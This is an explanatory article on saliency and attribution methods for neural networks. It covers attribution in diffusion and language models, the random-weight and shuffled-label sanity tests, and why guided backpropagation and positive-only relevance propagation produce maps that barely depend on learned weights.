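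The saliency maps had trouble with dark features. In the map for eyeglasses, the correct part of the face lit up but the glasses stayed dark. To find out whether the concept score or the gradient was at fault, Brocki and Chung pasted squares into photographs so that they knew what the map should highlight. They scored 20,000 images for each colour of square, half with the square and half without. The concept score was clearly higher for images with a square, whether black or blue, so the encoder had detected both. However, the map highlighted the blue square but only some edges of the black one.

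Brocki and Chung attribute this to the gradient calculation but do not identify the exact cause. Rectified Gradient's threshold may contribute, since a uniform dark area probably produces weak activations. A dark patch in one of these maps is therefore not evidence that the encoder ignored that part of the photograph. Painting over the black square and recomputing the concept score would measure the square's influence directly.

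### The encoder and the decoder

Both kinds of map are computed through the encoder, from the latent vector back to the pixels of an existing image. The calculation does not use the decoder, the part that generates images, so replacing it with one that produces random noise would leave every map unchanged.

In an autoencoder, the pixels that determine a latent variable can differ from the pixels it controls. Suppose every training image has two pixels of equal brightness. The encoder copies the left pixel, z = x₁, and the decoder sets both pixels to z, so every reconstruction is perfect. A saliency map for z highlights only the left pixel, because the encoder doesn't use the right one. But raising z brightens both pixels of the generated image, so the map misses half of what z controls.

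A researcher can see what a latent coordinate controls by decoding a latent vector, changing that coordinate, decoding again and subtracting one image from the other. *Attri-VAE* (Cetin, Stephens and colleagues, 2022) trains an autoencoder on heart scans so that chosen latent coordinates rise and fall with known attributes, such as the volume of a region of the heart. It uses the method of Liu and colleagues to show which parts of a patient's scan influenced the volume coordinate. It also changes that coordinate and decodes the result to show how the generated scan responds. A standard generative adversarial network has no encoder, so only the decoding procedure is available unless someone trains one.

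### Gradients through denoising steps

With a text-to-image diffusion model, people usually want to know how the prompt affected the picture. The earlier figure of nearly eight million backward passes comes from treating every pixel as a separate target score. Using a single score for the whole picture, such as the probability an image classifier gives to "hat", would take only 30 passes, one for each denoising step.

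Even one such calculation uses a lot of memory. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every step until the backward pass reaches them, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps, as *Learning Fast Samplers for Diffusion Models by Differentiating Through Sample Quality* (2022) explains. The usual remedy is to discard most of these results and recompute them when needed. *DITTO* (2024), a method for controlling a music generator, keeps only the small noisy latent from each step and recomputes the rest, which doubles the number of times the model runs.

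Another way to save memory is to stop the backward pass early. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), a method for fine-tuning video generators, computes the gradient through only the last one to four denoising steps. Going from one step to four raised peak memory from 56 to 75 gigabytes. Stopping early may be good enough for fine-tuning, but it is risky for explaining how a prompt affects the output, because words can have their main effect in the early steps. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes an experiment on an image generator with four denoising steps. Suppressing the internal features for "cat" in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of the images, while suppressing them in the last two never removed it. A gradient through only the last two steps would therefore leave out the steps where "cat" mattered most.

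Long chains also make the gradient unreliable. By the chain rule, the derivative of the final picture with respect to the starting point is a product of one factor per step (each factor is a large table of numbers). If every step multiplied a small difference by 1.3, 30 steps would multiply it by about 2,600. The gradient would explode, and a change too small to notice at the start could lead to a different picture. If every step multiplied the difference by 0.8, only about 0.1% of it would remain after 30 steps, and the gradient would almost vanish.

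This is one reason why small changes to the input can have such large effects in diffusion models. Another is that the early steps settle the layout and the later steps build on it. The random starting noise also has a strong effect. According to *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024), the seed, the number that determines this noise, influences the location, size and depth of objects, and a classifier could identify an image's seed with over 99.9% accuracy. Anyone comparing two prompts should therefore use the same seed for both, although a changed word can still alter the layout.

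A target score based on the picture's content is less fragile than one based on the colour of a fixed pixel. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, built such a score and avoided the long backward chain. They trained a language model to answer questions about the finished picture from the denoiser's internal activity at a single step. To study the colour of a door, they generated two pictures from the same noise, one from a prompt with "red door" and the other from the same prompt with "blue door". The target score was the log-probability of the answer for one picture minus that of the answer for the other. They used a version of Integrated Gradients to attribute this score to 1,375 internal components of the denoiser at step 6 of 28.

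A high attribution here means that a component influenced the language model's answer, not necessarily the picture. To test whether the top-scoring components also influenced the picture, Yamamoto and colleagues replaced those components' outputs in one run, at every step, with the outputs from the other run. Replacing the top four gave the picture the other run's attribute in 56.2% of cases, and replacing the top 32 did so in 86.3%, compared with 12.5% for 32 randomly chosen components. This is good evidence that the attributions found components that matter, though another AI model judged the pictures and nobody checked its judgements against people's. The attributions go to parts of the denoiser, so they don't identify which word or which region of the noise was responsible.

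### The Attribution Contract

Language models have a different difficulty. The probability of the next token is a natural target score, but each word that the model writes is both an output to explain and an input that can receive credit. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attributions for such models have no fixed meaning until the researcher has made five choices:

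- **Score:** the number to explain, such as a token's probability or the logarithm of that probability.
- **Conditioning:** what stays fixed while the saliency method varies the rest.
- **Output:** the token, passage or intermediate state to explain.
- **Process:** how the model generates, for example one token at a time or by repeated unmasking.
- **Eligible features:** the parts of the input that can receive attribution.

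Nguyen calls this set of choices an Attribution Contract. In his example, a model is asked to translate "The dog is black." into French and writes "Le chien est noir." When the output to explain is "noir" and every earlier token is eligible, most of the attribution goes to "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective likely. If the method holds the French words fixed and only the prompt is eligible, most of it goes to "black". A third option is to explain the whole French sentence, using the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, again with only the prompt eligible. The model, the text and the saliency method are the same in all three cases.

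Holding the French words fixed means keeping them at their real values while Integrated Gradients moves only the English words from the baseline to the real input. The model still uses the French words, but their attribution is exactly zero. The attributions of the English words therefore add up to what the prompt contributed given those French words, not to everything that went into choosing "noir".

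Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading the first kind of map as if it were the second. For example, a model may summarise a document and include a false fact. A map over all earlier tokens gives most of the credit to the summary's own preceding words and little to the document. The document may still have contributed to the mistake. Preceding words nearly always help to predict the next one, and the model may have written them because of something in the document. A researcher looking for a misleading passage should hold the summary's words fixed and compute the false fact's attribution over the document alone.

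### How much the choices matter

Nguyen measured the effect of these choices on OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model. He took 120 questions from a public question-answering dataset, let the model write answers of up to 16 tokens, and applied Integrated Gradients with a baseline in which every token's vector was zero. For each token the model wrote, the target score was its logit (the raw number that the softmax converts into a probability).

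When any earlier token could receive attribution, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total absolute attribution, the question 25% and the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the question) 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, much of it to the first token in the sequence, which acts as an attention sink. The model's own tokens received slightly more than the question even though the answers were very short, and their share might well be larger in longer answers, which contain more of them.

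He then changed one choice at a time and compared how the two versions ranked the prompt's tokens. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| What changed | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit or log-probability as the score | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit or probability as the score | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability or probability as the score | 0.47 | 0.43 |
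| Model's own tokens eligible or held fixed | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The third row is surprising because the probability and its logarithm rise and fall together. At any single input, their gradients differ only by a factor equal to the probability, so plain gradient maps for the two scores would rank the tokens identically. Integrated Gradients averages gradients over a path, and the factor changes along the way. With probability as the score, the average depends mostly on the part of the path where the token is already likely, whereas with log-probability the rest of the path counts too. Changing the score, which many researchers would leave at the software's default, can therefore replace more than half of the top five tokens.

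Some of the disagreement in the table may be numerical error, because Integrated Gradients works poorly on OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. The model's layers contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. As Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the real input, the router can suddenly switch experts, making the output jump by an amount that the gradients don't include. For example, a function that equals x below 0.5 and x + 1 from 0.5 upwards rises by 2 between 0 and 1. Its gradient is 1 on both sides of the jump, so Integrated Gradients accounts for only half of that rise, however many points it uses.

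Nguyen measured this completeness error as the gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in the score, divided by that change. On 60 of the questions, the median error was 56% with 20 points on the path, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. He then froze the routing, so every point on the path used the experts the router had picked for the real input. The median error fell to 37% with 50 points and 17% with 200. Freezing reduced the error on all 60 questions with 50 points, and on 57 of them with 200.

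The drawback of frozen routing is that the calculation follows a network that uses the same experts for every input, unlike the real model. In Nguyen's terms, this is a change in conditioning. For comparison, he tested Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model in which the order of unmasking stays fixed during the calculation. The calculation's error generally fell as the number of points grew, to 18% with 256 points in one version and 13% with 2,048 in another. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the frozen-routing test.

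Token rankings can still be informative when the completeness error is large. Nguyen ran deletion and insertion tests on the OLMoE attributions, with up to 12 tokens in each. The ranking beat random orders for 91% of target tokens in the deletion test and 78% in the insertion test, although beating a random order is a weak test. The completeness error was only weakly related to these results, with rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.22. A statement such as "the question received 25%" implies that the attributions account for the full total, but on this model the total can be off by about half. It seems safer to use the order of the tokens and treat the shares as rough.

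The deletion test has to use the same five choices as the map. If a map explains a reply in terms of the prompt, the researcher should remove words from the prompt and recompute the probability of the original reply. Letting the model write a new reply would instead show what it would have said without those words.

### Long replies and diffusion language models

Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, and almost all of this text is both output and input for what the model writes next. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) use occlusion to measure how each part of the text influences later parts. They divide the question, the reasoning and the answer into units such as sentences, remove one unit at a time, run the model on what is left, and record how much the average log-probability of each later unit changes.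 A text of 100 units needs about 100 forward passes, which produce a table of the influence of every unit on every later one. The table shows, for example, whether a sentence in the reasoning depended on the question or on an earlier sentence.

Across four reasoning models, the question's units had a strong influence at the start of the reasoning, then less, then more again from the middle onwards. Wei and colleagues suggest, but haven't yet confirmed, that the models return to the question to check an answer. The method keeps the wording of the later units fixed, so it can't show whether the model would have reached the same answer another way without a particular step.

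Diffusion language models revise many positions over many steps, so a researcher also has to choose when to compute the map. In *Diffusion-CAM*, Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026) study versions that answer questions about photographs. They sum the logits of the answer's tokens to get the target score, then apply the Grad-CAM formula at a step where the network's activity still contains the whole image, which in one model is only the first step. They then dim weak areas of the map and subtract patterns that they associate with repeated words such as "the". The resulting maps overlap better with human-labelled objects. But dimming the background would make almost any map look more focused, so the overlap is weak evidence about whether the dimmed areas influenced the answer.

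*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) computes a separate map for every layer and denoising step. The baseline is the network's activity with the prompt masked and the partly written reply left in place. The target score is how strongly the model favours either the tokens it has filled in so far or a fixed reply that the researcher supplies. With 1,000 points on the path, the attributions summed to within 0.8% of the correct total, but the main analyses used only 12 points.

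In one experiment, Aswal and Hudelot used puzzles in which a chain of facts leads to one of two options. The share of positive attribution on the right chain was nearly the same in 286 successes and 69 failures, although they had expected that irrelevant facts might draw attribution away from it when the model failed. They conclude that when the model fails, it finds the right facts but uses them incorrectly. The maps are consistent with this, but they come from one small model, and Aswal and Hudelot regard such results as hypotheses that interventions would need to confirm.

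## Testing saliency maps on networks with random weights

A trained network differs from an untrained network of the same design only in its weights, so everything it learned is in those weights. If a saliency method produces much the same map for both networks, the map can contain very little about what the trained one learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues turned this reasoning into two randomisation tests. They argued that a map that stays the same when the learned weights are replaced with random ones cannot help anyone debug the network, because anything it learned wrongly was in the learned weights. Researchers still apply the tests to new methods.

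In the simplest case, a linear model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so new weights always give a new map and the gradient passes the test. With a deep network and a more elaborate method, running the test is usually easier than working out the answer from the formula.

A saliency method that fails this test is unsuitable for any task that depends on what the network learned. Passing shows much less, because a method that drew new random noise every time would also pass.

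### The two tests

The weight test starts with a saliency map of one image for the trained network. The researcher then replaces learned weights with random numbers, computes the map again for the same image and the same class, and measures how similar the two maps are. There are two versions:

- In cascading randomisation, the researcher randomises the output layer first and computes a map, then randomises the next layer down as well, and continues until no learned weights are left.
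- In independent randomisation, the researcher randomises one layer at a time and leaves all the others as training set them. This shows which layers the map depends on.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight test on Inception v3, a large image classifier trained on ImageNet, randomising its weights in 17 stages. They also tested small convolutional and fully connected networks, which they trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. They drew the new weights from a narrow normal distribution centred on zero, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

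The label test destroys the relationship between images and labels. The researcher shuffles the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 7 may now have the label "2", and trains a new network on the shuffled data. The network can only memorise the labels, because no rule connects them to the images. Adebayo and colleagues trained their small networks to more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled training data, but those networks did no better than guessing on new images. The team then compared maps from these networks with maps from networks trained on the true labels, using the same test images. If maps of CT scans stayed the same after someone had shuffled the diagnoses, the maps would explain nothing about how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

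### How similar are two maps?

Adebayo and colleagues used four measures of similarity:

- **Spearman correlation with signs** ranks the pixels from the most negative attribution to the most positive and compares the two rankings.
- **Spearman correlation on absolute values** ranks the pixels by the size of their attributions, whatever the sign.
- **SSIM**, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of the two maps for brightness, contrast and pattern.
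- **HOG similarity** uses histograms of oriented gradients. It divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, counts the directions of the edges in each cell and correlates the counts. (The gradients in this name are changes of brightness across a picture and have nothing to do with the network.)

Identical maps score 1 on all four measures. To find out what unrelated maps score, they compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise, and every average was within 0.002 of zero. This is a rather weak baseline, because two saliency maps of one photograph are both computed from that photograph, and the noise is not.

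### The results of 2018

Cascading randomisation clearly changed the plain gradient maps and the Grad-CAM maps. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed on any of the networks, even when every weight was random. They also hardly changed under independent randomisation, whichever layer was random.

Another of their networks was trained to estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. Its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a network with completely random weights. A doctor who used the map to check that the trained network was looking at the right bones would have been just as reassured by the map for the random one.

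Grad-CAM passes the test, but this result depends somewhat on the similarity measure. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores stayed among the highest, along with those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, so a researcher who used only SSIM might have concluded that all three methods fail. Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth, so a measure that compares small windows probably gives any two of them a high similarity score.

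After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of Inception v3, the Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps of a photograph of a junco, a small bird, still showed the bird's shape. SSIM, HOG similarity and the Spearman correlation on absolute values reflected this similarity. But the Spearman correlation on signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, because randomisation had scrambled which pixels counted for the class and which counted against it.

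The label test mostly agreed with the weight test. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation maps looked different this time, but they still gave positive attributions to most of the digit, which a viewer could easily accept as an explanation. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input changed mainly in sign, and the digit remained clearly visible. The network had only memorised shuffled labels, yet Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate ones.

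### The comparison with edge detectors

An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness in an image. It needs no training and no network, so its output can't explain a classifier. Yet when Adebayo and colleagues ran one on ImageNet photographs, the results looked strikingly like some saliency maps. The closest matches came from guided backpropagation and its variants, whose maps had changed least in the weight test. When they blacked out everything in a photograph except its edges, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM also gave much the same maps as for the full photograph.

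Saliency maps that highlight edges are persuasive because edges tend to fall on the object. Viewers expect the evidence for "bird" to lie along the bird's outline, so a map that traces the outline confirms their expectation, whether or not the network used that outline.

A map that looks like a drawing of edges can still depend on the weights. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces SEAMS, a method that searches for a set of pixels sufficient to preserve the network's response. Its maps can resemble the output of an edge detector, so the paper includes a test on 100 ImageNet images with every weight randomised. The Pearson correlation (calculated on the values themselves, not their ranks) between the maps before and after randomisation was 0.278, and the selected regions shared only about 4% of their combined area. Appearance is therefore not a reliable guide to whether a map depends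 on the weights, and the randomisation test is necessary.

### Sizes without signs

A linear model with four input pixels can reproduce the split result of gradient times input. The image is (0, 0, 1, 1), where 0 is black and 1 is white. The trained weights are (3, −2, 1, −1) and the random weights are (0.5, 0.4, −2, 3).

| | Trained | Random | Rank correlation with signs | Rank correlation on absolute values |
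|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, −2, 1, −1) | (0.5, 0.4, −2, 3) | 0 | −0.74 |
| Gradient times input | (0, 0, 1, −1) | (0, 0, −2, 3) | −1 | 0.94 |

If we rank the products by absolute value and give tied pixels their average rank, the ranks are (1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5) for the trained model and (1.5, 1.5, 3, 4) for the random one. These are nearly the same, so the rank correlation is 0.94. If we keep the signs, the ranks are (2.5, 2.5, 4, 1) and (2.5, 2.5, 1, 4), which are exact opposites. The third pixel supports the output in the trained model and opposes it in the random one, and the fourth does the reverse. A heat map of absolute values would show two dark pixels and two bright ones for both models. The plain gradient doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't force the black pixels to zero.

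The dispute over signs began with a workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. They reported that explanations of networks with random weights were "both visually and quantitatively similar" to those of trained networks. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, defended the method in *A Note about*. They said the similarity came from taking absolute values in the analysis and from counting pixels that get zero attribution whatever the weights are.

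The second choice matters a great deal on MNIST, where nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image are black. With a black baseline, all of these get zero attribution from Integrated Gradients. Suppose a share p of the pixels is zero in both maps and the absolute values of the remaining pixels are completely unrelated. The expected Spearman correlation on absolute values is then about

3p / (3p + (1 − p)²)

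This gives a correlation of 0.86 when half of the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80% are, so the maps of two unrelated networks would appear almost identical. Sundararajan and Taly found the same effect in a simulation, where the correlation was above 0.8 when half of the pixels were zero.

They then repeated the weight test on 50 MNIST images. When they kept the signs, the correlation for Integrated Gradients fell to 0. When they used absolute values and left out the black pixels, it dropped sharply once the output layer was random, then levelled off at about 0.4. They attribute the remaining correlation to the method's last step, which multiplies by the difference between the image and the baseline. Two sets of random numbers multiplied by the same digit had an average correlation of 0.424, so 0.4 is about what one would expect from maps that share only the digit.

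Randomising the network also changed the pictures when Sundararajan and Taly showed positive and negative attributions separately. Parts of an "8" flipped from positive to negative. The trained network's map marked whole strokes, while the randomised networks' maps looked disjointed. The sum of the attributions also approached zero, because a randomised network no longer gives the right digit a high score. An ordinary heat map hides this because it is rescaled to a fixed range.

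The two groups now largely agree about the numbers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, the longer paper that replaced the workshop paper, reports the correlations with and without signs, and Integrated Gradients does change when the signs are kept. The groups differ on how much weight to give the heat map's appearance. Sundararajan and Taly say that they have not shown the method to be trustworthy, and that more work is needed on how viewers read the maps. Integrated Gradients seems to pass the test when people use the signed attributions, but to fail when they look at the usual heat map of absolute values, as many users do.

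In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of the last multiplication by leaving it out. On an Inception network, the maps without it looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, while the ordinary maps kept the shape of the object. SSIM was roughly half as high without the multiplication. The signed Spearman correlation was near zero for both versions, despite the visible difference between them.

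They also ran the test on text, using BERT, a language network they had trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The maps from both versions of Integrated Gradients changed, and the median similarity between old and new maps was close to zero. They suggest that this is because a token enters the network as a long list of numbers. The software adds up the attributions of these numbers to get one score for the token, and positive and negative attributions cancel. The averages come from only ten examples, but they are a reason not to assume that a method that fails on photographs will also fail on text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplication.

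### Object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object in a photograph and names the object, so a researcher can explain either the name or a coordinate of the box. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds of explanation on three detectors in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, using guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and a SmoothGrad version of each. They computed SSIM and also inspected 15 detections by eye, scoring the maps out of 7 on six criteria, such as whether the texture changed and whether the random network's map still picked out only the object.

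EfficientDet-D0, the newest detector, scored 7 with all four methods, and SSD scored 5 with all four. Faster R-CNN scored 5 with the two versions of Integrated Gradients but only 1 with the two versions of guided backpropagation. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the saliency method.

Guided backpropagation passed the test on EfficientDet-D0, but this isn't evidence in its favor, because that detector has no ReLUs. Guided backpropagation differs from ordinary backpropagation only at ReLUs, so on this network it computes the plain gradient. On Faster R-CNN, the random weights produced a checkerboard across the map. SSIM stayed fairly high because checkerboards resemble each other even when the grid has moved.

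Padmanabhan and colleagues say at one point that all the methods pass the weight test, because the maps changed in some respect, but elsewhere they say that Faster R-CNN fails it. This inconsistency is partly because the test has no agreed cut-off between a pass and a fail.

For the label test, they trained a version of SSD on sonar images of marine debris, with random class labels and noise added to the box positions. None of the methods failed, but for some objects only the intensity and texture of the map changed, so they suggest running the test separately for each class.

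Randomising the weights in only part of a detector can show which part the information in a saliency map comes from. *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps* (2023) tests this on a detector with a convolutional network followed by a transformer. With random weights in both parts, the maps were meaningless. When only the transformer was random and the convolutional part kept weights trained for object detection, the maps were very noisy but still showed some highlights on relevant objects.

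### Vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes them as tokens. Several groups have run the weight test on vision transformers, and the maps mostly changed. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomised the attention layers of a small vision transformer from the top down. The paper's method builds its maps from attention, and the example maps degraded severely.

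*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) redesigns the network so that each class score is a sum of contributions from the image patches, which can be drawn directly as a saliency map. As layers were randomised, the rank and Pearson correlations with the original map fell below 0.5 and then levelled off. Jeanneret and colleagues interpret the low values as evidence that the map shows what the model sees, but randomising the weights cannot establish that. The levelling off also means that some of the original map remains however many layers are randomised.

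Two papers can also use the same name for different tests. *Playing the network backward* (2026) left alone some of the attention layers that the 2025 paper randomised. Its "fully randomised" vision transformer keeps the trained values of the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values, of the normalisation layers, and of the vectors that encode each patch's position. A map that survives this version of the test may therefore still depend on learned weights.

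*Playing the network backward* also distinguishes the map from the calculation behind it. It treats the backward pass as a large set of paths from the output to the pixels and compares the paths in the trained network with those in the randomised one. The viewer sees only the totals at each pixel, which can stay similar even when the paths change drastically. The paper acknowledges that such a map is still inadequate for debugging, even though the calculation responded to the weights.

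The choice of similarity measure can also decide the result of this test. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a vision transformer for medical images that produces its own saliency map. After full randomisation, the rank correlation between patches in the old and new maps was negative, and the top tenth of patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. However, the maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, where 1 means they are proportional, and this figure alone would look like a clear failure to respond to the randomisation.

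Cosine similarity is high for any two maps whose values are all positive and fairly even. For example, the maps (5, 5, 5, 6) and (6, 5, 5, 5) have their brightest patches at opposite ends and a rank correlation of −0.33, but their cosine similarity is 0.99. In the same experiment, Integrated Gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.628. Its maps contain negative numbers, which let cosine similarity fall much further, so this figure is hard to compare with one for all-positive maps.

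### SplitLRP in 2026

New methods still fail the random-weight test. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (January 2026), Zimmermann and Loho split a trained ReLU network into two networks with no negative weights, so that the difference between their outputs equals the original network's output. They apply relevance propagation to the pair and call the result SplitLRP. For the test, they randomised only the last three layers of VGG16, a standard image classifier. The table gives the average similarity between the maps before and after randomisation.

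| Method | Spearman, with signs | HOG similarity | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP, four versions | 0.999–1.000 | 0.994–0.998 | 0.45–0.56 |
| Deconvnet | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.48 |
| Plain gradient | 0.416 | 0.188 | 0.35 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.274 | 0.365 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.102 | 0.303 | 0.58 |
| Gradient times input | 0.082 | 0.313 | 0.62 |

Randomizing the last three layers of VGG16 leaves the rank order of values in the SplitLRP maps practically unchanged. These layers turn visual features into class scores, so a map that doesn't depend on them can hardly explain why the network preferred one class to another. Zimmermann and Loho attribute this failure to the very large gradients that build up in networks without negative weights.

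Using SSIM alone would have given a different impression, because the maps of Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and DeepLIFT have higher SSIM scores than those of SplitLRP. SSIM is sensitive to brightness and contrast, which can differ between two maps even when both rank every pixel in the same order.

Zimmermann and Loho also write that their other two methods, SplitCAM and SplitGrad, changed more than all the established methods, particularly in Spearman correlation and SSIM. Their figures support this for SSIM, where every version of the two methods scored below 0.32, but not for Spearman correlation, where some versions scored above 0.7 and Integrated Gradients, an established method, scored 0.10.

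Other common tests would not have revealed SplitLRP's failure in the weight test. One version had a Spearman correlation of 1.000 in that test, yet its highest-scoring pixel fell on the object in 86% of images, compared with 80% for Integrated Gradients. It also did better than Integrated Gradients in a deletion test.

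## Why some maps ignore the weights, and what the test itself misses

The weight test shows that some saliency maps barely depend on what a network has learned, but it doesn't show why. Guided backpropagation and the deconvnet fail it because they change the backward rule at the ReLUs, which makes them roughly redraw the photograph. Several versions of relevance propagation fail because they multiply a long series of matrices with no negative entries, and such products lose nearly all information about the later layers.

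### How guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, analysed a small convolutional network with random weights. Each filter covers one small patch of the image at a time and fires if its dot product with the patch is positive. An output layer combines the responses into class scores. Nie and colleagues proved that, with enough filters, the guided backpropagation map for any class is approximately the input image. The plain gradient is random noise, as expected from random weights.

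A patch of two pixels is enough to see how this happens. Suppose the patch is (1, 0) and four filters fire on it:

| Filter | Weight for "cat" | Weight for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | −1 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | −1 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | −1 | 1 |
| (0.6, −0.8) | 1 | −1 |

The plain gradient multiplies each filter by its class weight and adds the results. This gives (0, −0.4) for "cat" and (0, 0.4) for "dog", which are opposites and look nothing like the patch. Guided backpropagation drops the filters with negative class weights. Its maps are (1.4, −0.2) for "cat" and (1.4, 0.2) for "dog", so both are close to a brighter copy of the patch.

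Every filter that fired has a positive dot product with the patch, so it has a component in the patch's direction. Its other components are as likely to be positive as negative, and they tend to cancel when many filters are added together. In a plain gradient, the class weights have both signs, so the components along the patch cancel too. Guided backpropagation keeps only positive weights, so these components add up.

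The trick works because each convolutional filter covers only a small patch of the image. The more numbers a patch contains, the more filters are needed to cancel the unwanted parts. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 numbers, and Nie and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 filters would bring the error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, every unit takes the whole image as input, which is 150,528 numbers for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. With 4,096 random units, the guided backpropagation map was noise. Even with 70,000 units and the image shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, the map was less clear than one from a convolutional network with 64 filters.

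The deconvnet doesn't check whether a filter fired, so its map on the small random network is also noise. Adding max pooling makes the image reappear in the map. The largest response in a neighbourhood usually comes from a filter that fired, so pooling selects nearly the same responses as the missing check would. The match is imperfect, which may be why deconvnet maps have an odd texture.

In a trained network, the first filters respond mainly to edges, so patches without edges disappear from the map. The map is then a partial copy of the photograph that looks like a line drawing, which is why it resembles the output of an edge detector.

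Information about the class is lost in the higher layers. In VGG-16, the class scores depend on the image through the units of the first fully connected layer, and Nie and colleagues found that the guided backpropagation maps of these units are nearly identical. The choice of class changes only the weight on each unit's map. Adding nearly identical maps with positive weights produces nearly the same map, brighter or dimmer, and rescaling removes the difference in brightness. If some weights were negative, the shared part could cancel and leave the differences between the units' maps.

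Nie and colleagues' experiments on VGG-16 are consistent with this account. They altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it still looked the same, but the network labelled it "busby", a fur hat. The plain gradient map changed greatly, while the guided backpropagation map hardly changed. They also tested the network with trained weights only up to the start of the last group of convolutional layers and random weights after that. The guided backpropagation map looked almost the same as for the fully trained network.

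Randomising only the first convolutional layer, however, made the map blurry, so guided backpropagation does depend on the learned weights in the early layers. This seems to conflict with the original weight test, in which Adebayo and colleagues reported no change even when every weight was random. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) traced part of that result to a bug in the 2018 code that left the maps identical when the early layers were randomised. Using other software, they still found that guided backpropagation ignores the later layers, so that finding doesn't depend on the bug.

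### Products of positive matrices

One popular version of relevance propagation, the z⁺-rule, gives relevance only to inputs that contributed positively. The shares between two layers then form a matrix with no negative entries, and the saliency map is the product of all these matrices applied to a vector v that selects the class:

map = Z₁Z₂…Zₙv

An example network has three layers of connections and two units at each level. An explanation of "cat" starts with all the relevance at the first output unit, (1, 0), and an explanation of "dog" starts with all of it at the second, (0, 1).

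| Layer | Shares from first unit | Shares from second unit | Result for "cat" | Result for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.3, 0.7) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.3, 0.7) |
| Middle | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.32, 0.68) |
| Bottom | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.496, 0.504) |

The two explanations have nothing in common at the start, but they are almost identical by the time they reach the pixels. At each layer, the result is a mixture of that layer's two columns of shares, so it must lie between them. Each further layer narrows the range of possible results.

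Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a product of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-one matrix as more matrices are multiplied. Every column of a rank-one matrix is a multiple of a single vector, so multiplying the matrix by any vector v gives a multiple of that vector. The later layers can therefore change the map's size or flip its sign, but not change its pattern. Programs rescale maps before drawing them, so the change in size isn't visible.

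Negative entries can prevent this. If the second unit's first share is negative in every layer of the example, the results are (−0.10, 0.42) for "cat" and (−0.40, 0.17) for "dog", which differ clearly.

To measure the effect in real networks, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at a late layer with two random vectors, propagated both back, and computed their cosine similarity at earlier layers. On VGG-16 and the deeper ResNet-50, the similarity reached at least 0.99 for nearly all the modified backward rules. For one photograph, the z⁺-rule's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly identical. Sixt and colleagues suggest that researchers overlooked the problem partly because the standard test photographs show a single kind of object.

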